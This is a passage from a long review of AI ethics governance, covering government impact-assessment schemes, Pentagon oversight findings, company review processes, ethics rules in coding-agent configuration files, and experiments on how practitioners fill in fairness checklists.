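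Suppose a system has a risk score of 90, or 53 per cent, which puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, or 79 per cent. One more point raises mitigation to 81 per cent and cuts the risk score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45 per cent, which moves the system to Level II. One mitigation point can therefore loosen the rules for the whole system, much as one extra "yes" could hide a missing bias test in the USAID checklist.

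Under another scoring rule, a team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. At the start of design, a team may not have decided which data to use, and the questions about data carry up to 55 of the 169 risk points. An early assessment can therefore make a system look safer than it is. The second assessment can correct this, but by then the department may have built the system with safeguards meant for a lower level. Canada could avoid this problem by having teams choose the option with the highest score until they know the answer.

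The score alone never stops a project, because even the highest level only adds requirements. The official responsible for the assessment also runs the programme that would use the system. That official can cancel the project, but has less reason to do so than an independent panel like the one that reviewed SPICE.

### What the published assessments show

Departments only have to publish the final assessment, so outsiders can't compare what a department thought about the finished system with what it thought at the start of design. That comparison would be some of the best evidence on early review. If departments released both versions, researchers could count how often the answers changed and check whether the design changed with them.

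Few final assessments had appeared by 2024. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article in The Conversation, reported 18 in the five years since the directive's introduction. The World Privacy Forum found in the same year that nearly half of the published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa noted in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be available on the government's open data portal, "and some are".

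The government has since opened a public register of its AI systems. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports more than 400 systems in 42 institutions. Dividing 18 by 400 would not give a compliance rate, because the two counts are more than a year apart and the directive may not cover many of the registered systems. It doesn't cover systems that make no decisions about people, and it applies mainly to systems from April 2020 onwards. Still, if nearly half the assessments come from one department, either the others automate very few decisions or some of them have not published what they should. Scassa suggested that the register link each system to its assessment, which would let anyone count those that are missing.

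Publication also doesn't show that an assessment came early enough to matter. *Impact assessment in governments*, the Scottish Government's review of research on government impact assessments in general, found several studies that criticised officials for assessing a policy after they had made the main decisions. Some health impact assessments were not finished in time to reach the decision-makers. The review also found little information about when assessments had taken place, as opposed to when they should have. That information is missing for most AI schemes too.

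### Rules in Europe and Australia

The European Union's AI Act contains a comparable duty, but it applies later in a project. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private companies such as banks that evaluate creditworthiness, to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must send the results to a national authority and update the assessment if the facts change. An amendment has postponed this duty to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

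Article 27 applies to the organisation that uses a system, which is often not the organisation that built it. If the Act classed the patient-ranking tool as high-risk, a public hospital that had bought it could discover the problem with the bills during its assessment and refuse to use the tool, but it could not change the tool's target. The Act imposes other duties on manufacturers, but this assessment comes too late to influence the specification.

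EU-funded researchers can do the same kind of assessment while still planning their projects. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for the ethics review of projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. The European Commission's research department issued the guide in May 2026. It has one questionnaire for researchers and another for reviewers, and follows the assessment duties in the AI Act. Mantelero wrote it because the traditional EU ethics review does not specifically examine fundamental rights.

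The guide is advice and creates no new obligations. It includes a warning that reviewers may see different problems in very similar projects and want different remedies. This is awkward for applicants, but it supports Lavin and colleagues' view that a panel's make-up affects what it finds.

Dutch public bodies piloted an assessment of this type, FRAIA, before the European rules arrived. In a report on the pilots, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended working out how FRAIA fits with Article 27 and with the other risk, impact and compliance assessments that organisations already complete. It also recommended that government bodies share their work, because several municipalities may use the same algorithm. Both recommendations address duplication. A civil servant who answers similar questions on four forms probably doesn't think four times as much about the algorithm, and ten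 towns that assess the same product separately may all rely on the same statements from its supplier.

The Australian state of New South Wales has required its agencies to assess their AI projects since March 2022. Agencies complete a self-assessment, now called the AI Assessment Framework, and should return to it as a project moves from design to use. In the original version, the officials responsible for the project's outcomes, technical performance, data and use of results answered the questions. Projects that cost more than 5 million Australian dollars also went to a review body outside the agency. A cost threshold is convenient, but cost is a poor measure of possible harm. A hospital can spend very little to train a model on its own records and use it to rank thousands of patients.

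Some government schemes stay closer to Lavin and colleagues' advice because they are voluntary. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), written for Britain's Department for Business and Trade, covers a project from the decision to use AI to the system's retirement. Staff first test their idea against six ethical principles, then log what they considered and decided at each stage. The log would give a new reviewer much more information than the one-line ethics entries on the sample TRL Cards. The department requested the guide partly on the advice of the government's internal auditors, which suggests that they saw a gap in its controls, but staff do not have to follow it.

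### The Pentagon's unfinished programme

The United States Department of Defense has promised to consider ethics throughout the life of an AI system. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's progress in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

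The department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and calls its way of applying them Responsible AI. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, including developing the tools and processes that staff would need to apply the principles at every stage, from design to use. By April 2026, 29 of the tasks were incomplete. A central office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out with their own people. Who signs off a project, and who can stop it, therefore depends largely on each service's arrangements.

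In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten of these services and agencies about one AI project each. EconoTimes reports the main answers.

| Question about the project | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Does guidance establish an oversight body, or begin to? | 9 yes |
| Does guidance take steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 yes |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
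| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Do the project's requirements match the tenets of Responsible AI? | 4 said that none did |

Nine of the ten respondents had an oversight body or were setting one up, but four had no requirements that matched the tenets. At least three therefore had a current or planned oversight body but no Responsible AI requirements in the specification for its reviewers to test the system against. Madaio and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by having teams set fairness criteria before building a prototype. Without such requirements, reviewers can still ask good questions, but they have to persuade the team to accept a new requirement instead of pointing to an existing one.

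The survey covers only a small part of the department's work, and GAO warns that the results don't represent the rest. It also relies on officials' accounts of their own projects. They had little reason to make themselves look worse, so their unfavourable answers are probably more reliable.

Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) also describes some practical obstacles. A Marine Corps respondent said that the tools for Responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, and an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Repeating reviews won't solve the supplier problem, because a panel that can't find out what data a model was trained on will leave the same question blank each time.

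The department also lacks people to do the work. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled three of them by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. GAO had already recommended that the department finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025.

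Coordination also broke down when a council of officials from across the department, which is supposed to discuss problems with Responsible AI, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Its organisers blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four services and agencies told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The council has no charter setting how often it must meet, so its meetings could lapse again. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General had also found that the department's AI policy was overdue and the roles of its central AI office were unclear.

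These findings show how easily a large organisation can keep a commitment to ethics at every stage in its official documents while the meetings stop and the posts stay empty. They don't show that a missed review caused a particular weapon or program to do harm. The department has accepted both of GAO's new recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. Outsiders will struggle to follow its progress because, as GAO noted in separate work on generative AI, the department is exempt from publishing an inventory of its AI uses as other federal agencies do.

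### A change in what "responsible" means

In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a new strategy that puts speed first and calls for an "AI first" force. GAO reports that the strategy also clarified the meaning of Responsible AI. Under the strategy, the department should use models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and make a model's "objectivity" one of its main criteria when buying AI.

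Usage policies are conditions that AI companies place on the use of their products, such as a ban on certain kinds of surveillance. A reviewer with an ordinary ethics checklist might count such a condition as a safeguard. Under the strategy, the same condition is a reason to choose another supplier. One argument for this is that a military that answers to elected leaders may not want a company to decide which lawful operations it can carry out. But a supplier's condition is one of the few checks that does not depend on the department's own staff, and the department has very few staff to carry out checks.

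Repeated reviews may not hold a project to a single standard, a limitation missing from the debate over early and late review. At each review, a panel applies whatever standard the organisation holds at the time. If leaders redefine "responsible" halfway through, a project could pass its early reviews under one meaning and its later ones under another, yet the record would show an unbroken series of approvals. Panels could guard against this by recording which version of the checklist they used and which questions have changed since the last review.

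### Microsoft and Meta

Companies can write stricter rules than governments because they control the whole project, but they disclose less about what happens in practice. Microsoft, where several of the researchers behind the fairness checklist work, published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022. The standard requires a product team to complete an impact assessment early, usually while defining the product and its requirements, and to get the reviewers' approval before development starts. The team must then update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before the product moves to a new release stage.

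Microsoft's standard puts the first review earlier than Lavin and colleagues' main ethics conversation, which comes at Level 4. A Microsoft team that followed the standard would discuss the purpose of the hospital model before anyone trained it. The team should not proceed without the reviewers' approval. But the standard doesn't require completed assessments to be published, so people outside Microsoft can't count how many teams start on time or how often reviewers refuse approval.

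In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of privacy and other risks in new features. Human reviewers had previously done most of them. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues.

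Automation removes much of the work of repeating reviews, because software can run a checklist after every change and apply the same standard to every team. For a well-known problem, such as a feature that collects data without permission, this may work better than a panel of bored or tired reviewers.

Automation fits Lavin and colleagues' main reason for repetition less well, because an automated review involves no new people. The questionnaire also depends on the product team to describe its own feature. A team that had not noticed the gap in medical bills would describe its hospital model as a tool for finding patients at risk, and software could approve the model from that description as readily as a panel would. The hardest decision in such a system comes before the review, when a person or software classifies a feature as low-risk.

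### What researchers have found inside companies

Much of the evidence on whether companies' rules reach the people who build AI comes from interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of these people, published between 2019 and August 2025, and finds that practices changed markedly over that period. In the early studies, responsible AI usually depended on a few committed individuals without formal authority. Developers came across bias by accident or raised it in informal chats, and one company told its staff to respond to public scandals and ideally avoid them, rather than look for harmful bias.

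In studies from 2023 onwards, many companies had specialist jobs, such as responsible AI engineer or ethics specialist, and regular procedures for testing fairness. Some had compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees. A few counted the quality of employees' documentation towards their performance targets, which gives employees a reason to keep records that a later panel can use.

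Deng and colleagues also found that teams were starting earlier. They treat Passi and Barocas's study of a car finance company, where nobody openly discussed fairness while the target was changing, as typical of the earlier period. Five studies from 2024 and 2025 describe many teams that look for bias in their training data and consider the effects on marginalised groups while still defining the problem. This is the best available sign that the advice to start early has affected ordinary practice. The people a system will affect still tend to be involved late. Companies mostly consult users after settling the main features, when users can report faults but can no longer influence the system's purpose.

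These findings describe a trend in the research, which may differ from the trend in companies. The early and late studies mostly asked different people at different firms. As companies created specialist jobs, researchers could recruit the specialists, who naturally describe a more organised process than a lone engineer would have in 2019. One study avoids this problem because its author interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people in general had come to take AI ethics more seriously, though attitudes are easier to change than routines.

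The methods are also narrow. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees who say their team considers bias at the outset may be describing the official process, or the last project that went well. Most studies drew on people in the United States or Europe, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

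Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, including the first author and Solon Barocas, who co-wrote the car finance study. Microsoft has an interest in the conclusion that companies have become more responsible. All nine had also written papers of the kind they were reviewing. But their account of the industry is unflattering. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI work, and more than 120 found that even the people assigned to it often lack the training. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws on discrimination and privacy already apply, some organisations made fairness testing a formal requirement without providing anyone who knew how to do it.

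Deng and colleagues therefore give good reason to believe that reviews have become more common and begin sooner than in 2019, but much less reason to believe that every project gets one at every stage. A requirement that nobody has the time or skill to meet would appear in these studies as progress in one section and a problem in the next.

### When AI writes the code

Rules for project reviews are based on the assumption that people do the work between meetings. Increasingly, AI agents write the code, following instructions that developers put in configuration files. An ethical instruction in such a file can apply to every task the agent does, far more often than any panel could meet.

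Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, searched for such instructions in 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 public software projects, collected in August 2026. They used two language models to sort the files by the Australian government's eight ethical principles, and checked samples by hand. About 39 per cent of the files and 62 per cent of the projects contained at least one statement that matched a principle.

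The figure overstates developers' attention to ethics because Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content fitted a principle, whether or not the developer had ethics in mind. Many of these instructions were ordinary good practice, such as keeping passwords out of the code or reporting that a test had failed. Accountability was the most common principle, appearing in 21 per cent of files, and usually meant that the agent should ask a person before making a change. Of the accountability files that Gao and colleagues read closely, 60 per cent called for such approval, but only 16 per cent called for a person to review the finished work.

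Fairness appeared in 5.6 per cent of files. The researchers read 93 of these, and all were about matters such as translation or access for people with disabilities. None mentioned discrimination or bias. In a random sample of this size, finding none would be plausible if about 3 per cent of all the fairness files mentioned them, but surprising if the share were much higher. Part of the explanation may be that many of the projects make ordinary software, such as file converters, that isn't used to judge people and so doesn't need rules about matters like comparing patient groups.

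The instructions also protect different people than an ethics checklist is meant to. They mostly concern the developers who work with the agent and the people who maintain the project. Users of the finished software come up less often, and society hardly at all. An agent that built the hospital model under typical instructions would ask before deleting a file and report honestly which tests it had run. It could follow every instruction and still train the model to predict medical bills, because that choice was in its specification.

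If developers come to rely on these files, the early review becomes more important, because an agent can turn a specification into working code so quickly that a team may have a finished product before its second review. A team could instruct the agent to stop and ask about the model's prediction target whenever somebody changes it. That would cover the kind of change that the car finance company missed between formal decisions.

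Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow the instructions. Developers can enforce some rules with permission settings or with hooks, scripts that run automatically when the agent takes certain actions. These suit simple rules, such as a ban on deleting records, but it is hard to see how a short script could decide whether a proxy label treats two groups of patients equally. None of the 1,417 settings and hook files in the study dealt with fairness.

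## How people fill the checklists in

A rule that gets a team to hand in a completed checklist can't make anyone think about the questions. Box-ticking, which means completing the list without thinking about it, can come from a few small decisions that each make sense to the person making them, even if nobody is lazy or acting in bad faith.

Suppose an engineer on the hospital project gets Microsoft's impact assessment form two days before a review. One fairness goal on the form is that the system should work equally well for different demographic groups. The engineer has to name the groups at risk and explain how the system might fail them, or enter "N/A" if the goal doesn't apply. The model doesn't use race, so the goal seems not to apply. A proper answer would mean asking colleagues for patient records and might reveal a problem that delays the release, while entering "N/A" takes a second.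 If the reviewers only check that no box is empty, they will accept either answer, and the engineer will know at the next review that "N/A" is enough.

If the form exists mainly to satisfy a client, the team can also fill it in after building the model, since the client will get the same document either way. But by then the answers can no longer influence the specification.

Practitioners predicted much of this in the 2020 workshops on the fairness checklist. The most detailed evidence that it happens comes from Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" means responsible AI). They watched people at work, then ran an experiment.

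### Twenty-two hours at one organisation

Between April and November 2023, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI practices. They attended three meetings of its governance team, which wrote the templates and trained people to use them, and eight meetings of project teams. They also watched four one-to-one sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist, and interviewed people from both sides. They had planned to help improve the templates, but came to think the templates weren't the main problem.

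One data scientist who was filling in a template about a system's design skipped the sections on fairness and validation and traced only the data sources, which she needed for her own task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. Another team completed its templates retrospectively, solely to show clients that it had complied. At the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing, and people treated it as minor compared with client deadlines.

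After attending several of the project's meetings, the researchers also asked a data scientist about possible concerns, and the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. If people associate unfairness only with race and gender, a project that involves neither seems safe, and they don't consider privacy, safety or other groups. This is a conjecture, but the habit is risky, since the commercial tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was biased even though it didn't use race as an input.

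A lack of guidance doesn't explain the disengagement. The governance team explained the purpose of the templates, broke the work into steps, coached people and followed up on their progress. The data scientists still did the minimum, and only when their managers asked.

The study covered a single organisation, which didn't let the researchers record anything, so they relied on more than 50 pages of notes. They saw meetings and working sessions, and may have missed conversations about ethics at people's desks. The developer's remark suggests that some of the templates were optional, so part of the study is about people ignoring a form rather than ticking boxes on a compulsory one. If the templates had been compulsory, people couldn't have ignored them, but they might have filled them in for their clients, as one team did.

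The data scientist who saw no concerns may have been right, since some projects carry little risk, and Nahar and colleagues don't show otherwise. But a review panel can't tell from "none" on the form whether the person thought about it for a week or not at all. To find out, the panel has to ask how the team reached its answer.

### Ordinary stories and surprising ones

Nahar and colleagues wanted participants for their experiment who were not already committed to responsible AI. Such people rarely volunteer for studies of it, so the researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning models. They received 291 replies and screened out the suspicious ones and the people most interested in responsible AI. They got usable results from 29 practitioners. Despite the screening, five of these were "champions", the researchers' term for people who promote responsible AI on their own initiative.

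Each participant filled in two fairness sections of Microsoft's form, in random order, for a system from their own work. One section was about access to resources and opportunities, and the other was about stereotyping and demeaning people. Everyone completed their first section without help. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to read one of two kinds of short story about harm their system might cause. The session took about an hour, including background questions and a closing discussion.

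A language model wrote all the stories. It produced the ordinary ones from a single prompt. For the surprising ones, which the researchers call "sticky stories", it looked for people the team might overlook, then rewrote predictable plots, added concrete details and picked the two stories with the most serious harm. In the paper's opening example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs, and only one employee uses the accessible lift. The system keeps postponing that lift's maintenance because so few people ride in it, until the lift breaks down with him inside.

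| Average per person | Ordinary stories: first section (no stories) | Ordinary stories: second section | Surprising stories: first section (no stories) | Surprising stories: second section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Broad kinds of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |
| Narrower kinds of harm | 1.38 | 0.54 new | 1.06 | 1.88 new |

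On the second section, people with surprising stories spent twice as long as people with ordinary ones and found more than four times as many new kinds of harm. The paper's introduction reports a tenfold difference in time, but that figure compares how much each group's time increased from the first section to the second. In absolute terms, the difference in harms found was modest, at about one more per person.

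Nahar and colleagues tested the differences with an analysis of variance, allowing for the order of the sections and for each person's experience, awareness of responsible AI and record of promoting it. The test's F value compares the variation between groups with the variation among people in the same group, and is usually close to 1 if the groups differ only by chance. For the relative increase in time, F was 31.37. If the kind of story made no difference, a value that large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. F was also large for new kinds of harm (19.43 for the broad kinds, p = 0.0002, and 22.39 for the narrower ones, p = 0.0001).

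The groups already differed before anyone read a story. The people who would later get surprising stories spent about two minutes less on the first section, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Their time then tripled, but from this lower starting point. The effect was still large after adjusting for time on the first section (F = 28.47, p < 0.001), so the low start alone doesn't explain the result.

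The participants' behaviour fits the numbers. People with ordinary stories tended to skim them. One asked whether they could just copy and paste a story into the form, and another wrote that the harm was as the scenarios had described. Six people had left the first section blank. Five of them then read surprising stories, and all five added harms to the second section. The sixth read ordinary stories and left the second section blank too. One of the five worked on code generation and had said at the start that they didn't really believe in responsible AI. After calling a story very implausible, this participant acknowledged that such a system could favour code written by English speakers.

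Seven participants worked for organisations that already required harm assessments, so they are the closest match for a team facing a compulsory checklist. The three who read ordinary stories listed obvious harms and routine remedies, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" The four who read surprising stories went further and began to connect the stories with gaps in their own work. Seven people are too few to establish a pattern, but their behaviour suggests that box-ticking depends partly on the material people are given, which an organisation can change more easily than their personalities.

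### What the extra minutes are worth

The experiment measured attention, which is only useful if it leads to better answers. Nahar and colleagues didn't check whether the harms people listed were likely or important. The selection process favoured the most severe stories over the most probable ones, so a team could fill its form with dramatic accidents and still miss a dull problem such as the gap in medical bills. Some of the added variety may also have come straight from the stories, because participants could copy down new kinds of harm they had read about.

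The researchers also looked for signs of critical reflection in what participants said while they worked. The most common was surprise or enthusiasm, which 17 people expressed, 15 of them in the group with surprising stories. This is weak evidence of deeper thought, since the researchers designed those stories to surprise people. A better sign is that nine people in that group connected a story to a past incident or a wider system, compared with four in the other group.

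Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants whether they had done anything as a result, and nine replied. The six who had read surprising stories described specific changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or setting stricter standards for labelling. The three who had read ordinary stories reported vague intentions, plans for later or no change. These answers are encouraging, but people who had made a change were probably more likely to reply, and nobody inspected the systems.

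The sessions also differed from ordinary work because a researcher was present, participants had to think aloud, and no client was waiting. This single-session study of 29 people is good evidence that the right story can make people spend longer on a form and consider more kinds of harm, but it didn't measure what anyone built.

Organisations can also make a form more relevant by rewriting its questions for their own products. In their later study of 13 practitioners at seven organisations, Madaio and colleagues found that adapting a fairness checklist created new work and raised disagreements about who should be in charge of it. They also thought the process could help people develop a shared language for discussing fairness. Team members who have argued over the wording of a question will probably find it harder to dismiss that question as somebody else's problem, though the rewriting takes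 more time than most teams want to give to the form.

### Datasheets and fairness software

Two earlier studies help explain when people notice ethical problems. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets, documents that describe a dataset's contents, collection and suitable uses. The 23 participants, mostly working engineers and students, had about 25 minutes to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops. The shops wanted to identify repeat offenders and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. Boyd deliberately chose photographs of mostly white men.

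Boyd randomly assigned 11 of 23 people to receive a datasheet along with the problem and the photographs. Seven of the 11 mentioned an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. Boyd expected a difference in this direction, but the groups were small. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if datasheets had no effect.

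In the interviews afterwards, Boyd began with indirect questions and then asked whether participants had noticed any potential ethical or legal issues. By the end, 22 of the 23 had named at least one. Most people without a datasheet could therefore recognise a problem but hadn't brought it up while working. This is good news for checklists, because they provide direct questions.

Yet the data scientist in Nahar and colleagues' field study was also asked a direct question and saw no concerns. This may be because the data scientist was judging his or her own team's work, while Boyd's participants were judging an invented system with several planted problems. Boyd's participants also had no deadline and nothing to lose by finding a fault, and they took part in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news. If this explanation is right, a panel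 should get more out of its checklist when someone from outside the team answers some of the questions.

Boyd's transcripts also show that a dry document can affect its reader. One engineer joked repeatedly, while reading the datasheet, about not caring what it contained. The engineer then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the data's impact on the people in the photographs, saw that the answer was "no", and began to feel uncomfortable about the task. This truthful "no" had more effect than the reassuring parts of the document. An organisation that presses its teams to turn every "no" into a "yes" before the review would lose this benefit.

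Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied software that, unlike a form, calculates numerical measures of fairness. They interviewed 30 practitioners, who talked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten who had no practical experience with fairness received a tutorial on a toolkit and then worked on a second model, which predicted how much people would use medical services.

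The toolkits helped. Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not naturally think about fairness, and afterwards they discussed unfair results and how to reduce them. But many people trusted the software too much. They applied every available measure without considering what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once certain numbers looked good. Six of the ten newcomers did this, as did four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. One participant said that fairness was "just a small checkbox" for many companies.

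This is still box-ticking, even though people ran the tests and could attach the results to a form. Many fairness measures compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can miss a badly chosen target, such as medical bills in the hospital example. Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits affected how people thought about harms the measures don't cover, or about whether the system should exist.

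Conversation seemed to matter more than software. The practitioners who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose their measures to suit the case. Some newcomers said the interviewer's questions did more than the toolkit to make them aware of possible harms. The interviews can't separate the effect of these conversations from the traits of the people who seek them out, but they do favour Madaio and colleagues' 2020 idea that the main use of a checklist is to start a discussion.

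Reviewers also can't assume that two teams mean the same thing by "yes". Balayn later found in *Harmful Impacts of ML* that neither developers' concerns about harm nor their ways of dealing with it were standardized.

### What a dull form can still do

Defenders of compulsory checklists can accept all this and reply that the form is there to give the one person who is already worried an official reason to speak, not to inspire everyone. An engineer who suspects that the hospital model underestimates some patients' needs may hesitate to interrupt a meeting about deadlines. If the agenda has a question about unequal performance, the engineer only has to answer it. One of Boyd's participants described the underlying fear: "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

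The experiment partly supports this reply. The five champions identified harms about equally well whichever stories they read, so they didn't need drama to take the form seriously. But they might have raised their concerns without a form, and the experiment can't show whether having one would have given them more courage in front of a manager.

The field study is less encouraging, because responsible AI came up only once in project meetings even though committed advocates in the organisation's governance team had templates, training materials and invitations to those meetings. The advocates may have lacked the power to hold up a project until somebody gave a proper answer. Practitioners similarly told Balayn and colleagues that they could point out harms, but that the people who had ordered the model made the final decision about using it. People can use a form to raise a concern, but somebody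 with authority has to be willing to act on it.

A checklist filled in just to tick the boxes may also mislead people who see it later. One of Boyd's participants took the mere existence of the datasheet as a sign that somebody had already discussed concerns about the data. This participant still read it critically, but a busier reader might not have. A later panel could likewise assume that a completed checklist means somebody has discussed the concerns it covers.

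### When the same form comes back

Lavin and colleagues want the checklist used at every review, so the most important question is how much attention people pay to it the third or tenth time they see it. None of the studies by Nahar and colleagues, Balayn and colleagues, or Boyd measured this. Participants in all three saw the material in a single session.

Repeating a checklist could reinforce people's attention to ethics or lose its effect over time. Nahar and colleagues suggest building their stories into checklists as recurring prompts, because research on learning indicates that lasting changes in attitude need reinforcement. They also cite research in which people lost interest in games as the novelty wore off, and they leave open whether the effect they found would last. Boyd suspected that people asked about ethics regularly might eventually answer "no" out of habit, and suggested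 asking at irregular intervals as an idea for later work, but did not test it.

Surprise is especially hard to repeat because a story is only unexpected the first time. A team could quickly generate new stories for every review, since the process took less than a minute of computing time on average in the researchers' tests. Credibility is a bigger obstacle. A language model judged 89 per cent of the surprising stories relevant, compared with 98 per cent of the ordinary ones, and the researchers found some of the surprising stories overly dramatic. After several reviews with stories about disasters that never happened, a team might stop believing them.

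Open questions may work better than yes-or-no ones when a checklist is repeated. A tired engineer can answer "no" to "Are there any fairness concerns?" without thinking. Answering "What does the model predict, and whose needs would that miss?" requires at least naming the model's target, though the engineer could still copy the previous answer.

An organisation that already repeats its checklist could count how many answers in its own files stayed the same, word for word, after the data or the target had changed. For a stricter test, it could plant a few errors in completed forms, as Schneider and colleagues did with requirements documents. If the fifth panel to see a form found fewer of the planted errors than the first, that would suggest reviewers had stopped reading closely.

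## Whether checklists change decisions and reduce bias

A team can answer every question on an ethics checklist carefully and in full, and still build the system it had already planned. To find out whether a checklist works, researchers have to measure more than the completed form. They can record what people say they would decide, how people change their projects, how biased the finished model is, or how much harm it does to the people it affects. The evidence gets scarcer towards the end of that list, where it would be most useful. Much of it also concerns related tools, such as codes of ethics, reminders and funding reviews.

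In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), Glen Berman, Nitesh Goyal and Michael Madaio, the lead author of the fairness checklist, examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of these tools. Most of the evaluations measured whether practitioners found a tool usable, with little attention to whether it changed what they built. Usability matters because a checklist that people can't follow won't help them, but it is also easier to measure. A researcher can test it in an afternoon, while testing for an effect on bias may mean waiting months for a finished model. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study with 26 practitioners in the United States, distinguishes the practices that AI ethics staff introduce from their effect on products, because success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other. Controlled experiments are rarer still, and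 Deng and colleagues found only two among their 161 studies of industry.

### What people say they would decide

Two papers provide the closest evidence on decisions, apart from the 29-person experiment with surprising stories, which counted the harms people wrote on a form. Both papers tested texts that people read shortly before making a choice, and neither tested a checklist.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, studied the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They asked 63 students and 105 experienced developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics and read a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then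 considered 11 short cases and, in each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one case, they could take the company's source code home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office to finish the work.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the cases, for students or professionals. In the hard-drive case, 84 per cent of professionals chose to stay at the office, both with and without the code. The professionals' answers differed most on another question about intellectual property, where 71 per cent of those with the code and 50 per cent of those without it chose the first option. Among students, the figures were 45 and 47 per cent, so the gap among professionals may well have been due to chance.

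The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. If people were evenly divided on a question, a sample of 105 would reliably detect a difference of about 27 percentage points between the groups, but could easily miss a 10-point difference. The comparison group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, which may have influenced them as much as the code influenced the others. Several earlier experiments in other professions found that people who saw a code made fewer unethical choices, while some found no effect.

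A code of ethics is also a weaker tool than a checklist, because it doesn't require a response. A developer can read that computing professionals should avoid harm, agree, and move on. A team using a checklist has to say what harm its project could do, although it can still answer carelessly.

An incidental result suggests that real examples of harm might make checklists more effective. One of the 11 cases resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the test-evading software. The other students were more willing to write it (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, so those who mentioned it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the result gives some support to DrivenData's rule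 that every item on its standard checklist needs a published example of real harm.

### When a changed decision is the wrong one

Arguments about fairness can change people's decisions without reducing bias. For *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) ran two online experiments, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants played an executive deciding whether to adopt an algorithm, in one case for hiring software engineers and in the other for small business loans. Each case ended with a worrying figure. In the hiring case, 71 per cent of the people the software recommended for technical roles were men.

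The researchers took these figures from studies in which the existing human process had produced larger disparities than the algorithm, so an executive who cared only about reducing disparities should have adopted the algorithm in both cases. A random third of the participants saw the figures for the human process, another third could click to see them, and the rest were not told about them.

In the first experiment, some participants read one of two published opinion articles between the two cases. One article argued that nobody can remove all bias from AI. The other argued that a biased algorithm can still be fairer than the people it replaces. The table shows each article's effect, relative to reading no article, in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person.

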